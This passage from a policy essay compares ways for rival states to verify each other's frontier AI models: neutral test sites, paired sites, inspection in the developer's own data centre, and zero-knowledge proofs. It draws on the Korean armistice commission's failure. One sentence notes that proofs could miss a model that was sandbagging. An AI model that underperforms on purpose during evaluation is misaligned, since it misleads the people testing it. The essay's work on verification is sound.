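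The South imposed similar restrictions from April 1954, and around the end of that year its chief of police told the Polish and Czechoslovak members that he couldn't guarantee their safety. By then the United States wanted to be rid of the commission, which couldn't stop the North from rearming but made it harder for the Americans to rearm.

On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it would suspend the commission's inspections in the South. In a note on behalf of the allied governments, Britain blamed the North's obstruction and called the Polish and Czechoslovak presence in the South an "inequitable burden", according to the summary in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956). The northern side offered to let the teams withdraw if the commission kept the right to send them back. The United States refused, although Britain, France and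 the Netherlands wanted more time for an agreed withdrawal, according to the State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*. The UN Command removed the last 16 people from the South on 9 June, and the teams in the North left over the next few days. A year later, the UN Command also suspended the ban on new weapons.

The commission still exists but has had no inspections to carry out since 1956. Its failure is a good reason not to let each rival nominate friendly "neutrals" with equal votes. It is weaker evidence against a neutral site, because the inspections took place on the two sides' own territory, where each could close a gate or withhold a document. Sending third-country inspectors onto the rivals' territory is roughly the reverse of what Harack and colleagues propose.

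The Korean case supports the worry that a third country will lose patience. In December 1954 Sweden's ambassador told the United Nations that an indefinite task was a heavy burden for a small country and that Sweden might reconsider taking part. Sweden and Switzerland still resisted American pressure to leave, partly because they feared trouble with China and the Soviet Union. A country hosting AI evaluations could likewise be unable to do the job properly and afraid to give it up.

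### Four ways to run the test

A and B have three main alternatives to a neutral site. They could use paired sites, where A's model goes to a site in B and B's model goes to a site in A. They could also test each model in the Prover's own data centre while the Verifier watches, or rely on cryptographic proofs instead of a shared site. The table treats A as the Prover, except where both states' models are involved.

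| Arrangement | What could leak | Who can most easily cheat | If one side quits | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral site | A's weights and B's tasks | The host, alone or with one rival | Each wipes its files, and the host may keep the chips | Construction could begin, but protection against a determined state is unproven |
| Paired sites | Each state's weights, to the other | Whichever state has the site | Each can seize what is on its soil | The same technology as a neutral site, needed twice |
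| Prover's data centre | B's tasks, to A | A | A keeps its model, its chips and perhaps B's tasks | Inspectors are available now, while monitoring devices are in pilots |
| Cryptographic proofs | B's tasks, to A | A, by submitting a model it doesn't use | A stops sending proofs, and there is nothing to seize | Possible for small models, too slow for the largest |

None of the four is ready for a test in which a hostile state would try hard to steal the files. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that states could get round the hardware-based checks until researchers made substantial progress. They expected whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence to be available sooner. In a more recent survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) also writes that the technical tools aren't ready to deploy. He says he isn't an expert, but nothing in the pilot projects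 described earlier contradicts him.

### Paired sites as an exchange of hostages

With paired sites, each state holds the other's weights at the same time. If B copies A's model, A can copy B's, so both have a reason not to. Harack and colleagues note that mutual vulnerability is central to nuclear deterrence and suggest that something similar might work for systems that license AI chips. The same idea could also apply to model weights.

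The deterrent depends on how similar the stakes are. Suppose the two models are about equally good. B would gain only 30 units by taking A's, since its own is nearly as strong. If A noticed, B would lose 30 when A took B's model in return, and another 20 when the agreement collapsed. B would end up 20 worse off, so it would have a reason not to steal.

Now suppose that A is far ahead. A's model is worth 100 to B, while B loses only 10 if its own weaker model is taken. B still loses 20 if the agreement collapses, so it gains 70 by stealing A's model. If B publishes its model's weights anyway, as several Chinese companies do, the model has no value as a hostage.

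An article in War on the Rocks describes a similar condition for a US-China agreement on declaring large training runs. Such an agreement plausibly suits both states if neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A state that thought stealing one model would give it a decisive lead wouldn't care much about having its own model stolen.

Even equal stakes deter theft only if the victim is likely to notice it. If the chance that A notices is 20%, B expects to gain 30 and lose 0.2 × 50 = 10, so B still gains by stealing. In this example, the chance would have to exceed 60% to deter B. Copying leaves almost no trace, and B controls the building, so 60% seems optimistic. A would also have to notice while it still held B's weights, because it could not use them to retaliate once both sites had wiped their machines.

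Paired sites are therefore better at preventing open seizure than secret copying. If B's soldiers stormed the site on B's soil, A would know at once and could seize B's machines at the other site, provided the tests ran on the same days and neither side had wiped its machines. A could detect a break-in at a neutral site in the same way, but it would have nothing of the host's to seize in return.

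The verdict is also vulnerable, because B could manipulate its own site so that A's model failed, and A could do the same to B's. If both did so, the states would be in a dispute and have no reliable information about either model. Commitments to both files would at least let them repeat the tests, but they would need a third location to do it.

### Tests in the Prover's own data centre

If the test takes place in A's data centre, A's weights never leave the country. B sends inspectors and encrypted tasks, and monitors the machines as the Americans monitored the gate at Votkinsk. This is the simplest arrangement to start with, because B needs some equipment in A's data centre anyway to confirm that the model A submits is the one A uses.

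The disadvantage is that A has physical access to the machines, so it might read B's tasks or falsify the verdict. Harack and colleagues think the Verifier would probably trust a neutral data centre somewhat more than one run by the Prover, even if the Prover tried hard to show it was honest. B could reduce the problem by supplying and guarding the test computers itself, as in the trusted cluster described earlier, but A could still take them by force.

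How much this matters depends on how valuable the tasks are. In the power-grid case, B could use flaws that software makers have already repaired and withhold the ones that aren't publicly known. A leak would then harm B less, but the test would be less reliable, because a model that could exploit only old flaws might look more dangerous than it was, and A could train its model to fail on flaws A already knew about.

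A and B can also each test the other's model in the other's data centre. Each host then has a chance to steal the visitor's tasks, so the two sets of tasks serve as hostages against theft. Exchanging tasks is safer than swapping weights, because each side can limit its loss by choosing which tasks to send. It would deter theft only if both sets were about equally valuable and someone was likely to notice a theft.

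### Proofs without a shared site

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing why. For an AI test, A gives B a cryptographic commitment to its weights. B sends the tasks, and A runs the model on its own machines. A then computes a proof that the committed weights produced the answers. B can check the proof on an ordinary computer and learns nothing about the weights except what the answers reveal.

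If the mathematics is sound, A can't invent an answer even though it owns every chip involved. That removes the worry about stolen attestation keys and the need for guards and a host. Dong makes the case for such methods from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. He writes that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

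That is true in principle, but proofs for large models take a long time. Harack and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, one run of a trillion-weight model would take about 19 hours to prove. A test with 1,000 runs would need more than two years, although many machines could share the work and newer systems should be faster. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that dramatic progress on these proofs could overturn many of their conclusions.

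Faster zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't be enough in the power-grid case, because a proof of this kind protects the Prover's secrets but not the Verifier's. A runs the model, so A sees B's tasks. To keep them hidden, B would have to encrypt them and A would have to run the model on the encrypted tasks, which slows a large model enormously, as secret-splitting does. Researchers would have to make both zero-knowledge proofs and encrypted computation practical, and make them work together, before A and B could replace the neutral site.

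Proofs could be useful sooner for checking that A uses the submitted model in its everyday work. A could attach them to a small random sample of its ordinary answers, and B would need less equipment in A's data centre. Like a test at a neutral site, the proofs could miss a model that A kept secret or one that was sandbagging.

### Would neutral soil make leaving costlier?

Harack and colleagues offer another argument for neutral data centres. If a state puts some of its computing power in a third country and would lose it by leaving the agreement, it has a reason to stay. They suggest that rivals could gradually move more chips there at the same pace, so that each increase reassures the other side. Evaluators could also test models in the building where they were trained, without moving the weights.

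The argument doesn't apply to a site that only runs tests. At $30,000 per chip, the 320 chips in the site described earlier would cost A and B about $10 million, a trivial amount for a state that wants to leave an AI agreement.

The site would have to be much larger to hold enough computing power that a state would mind losing it. Suppose A owns a million AI chips and moves a tenth of them to the host. At the power use assumed for the smaller site, these 100,000 chips would draw about 156 megawatts, more than half of the new capacity that Singapore announced in 2024. If A were China and the chips were American, the site would also be far above the threshold for an American export licence, so the United States could decide how large China's stake was.

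A large site would also give the host more influence. Harack and colleagues argue that running a neutral test site would bring the host little diplomatic or military power, and that having several sites in different countries would reduce it further. That seems right for tests, but a host that could switch off a tenth of A's computing power would have bargaining power over A, so A would want to spread its chips over several countries.

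If B cheats, the loss from leaving also falls on the wrong state. A's main response to a violation is to threaten to leave, and that threat is less believable if A would lose a tenth of its chips. The agreement could let the innocent side take its chips home first, but someone would have to decide which side was innocent, and both states would pressure the host.

Rivals could make leaving the agreement more damaging without using a third country. Harack and colleagues describe chips that need regular licences to keep running, which the Verifier could control. If A left the agreement, B would stop issuing licences and the chips in A's data centres would eventually stop working. A might accept this if B's chips depended on A in the same way, though Harack and colleagues concede that the arrangement looks like a vulnerability at first. A would also have the chips at home and plenty of time to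 break the lock. They think this might be easy if the lock is on a whole rack and extremely difficult if it is built into the chip.

So the claim is sound for large, shared data centres but adds very little to the case for a neutral test site. A and B should choose the site based on how well it protects their secrets.

### Combining the approaches

The rivals can use more than one method. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. In the ordinary sense of those words, inspectors in A's data centre are oversight, a zero-knowledge proof is proof, and neutral or paired sites are infrastructure. Shih and colleagues note that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

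In the power-grid case, B could start with oversight in A's data centre and run every test there that uses tasks it is willing to risk A seeing. These tests might settle many questions, since a model that breaks into simple targets has already failed. Only a model that passed would go to the neutral site to be tested on B's secret tasks, so the host would have fewer chances to steal anything.

If A refused to let its weights leave the country, B would have to decide whether the remaining uncertainty was worth exposing its best tasks. If both states had models of similar value and distrusted every available host, paired sites would be a reasonable alternative, preferably starting with older models. A state with a large lead would stand to lose more from paired sites than it gained.
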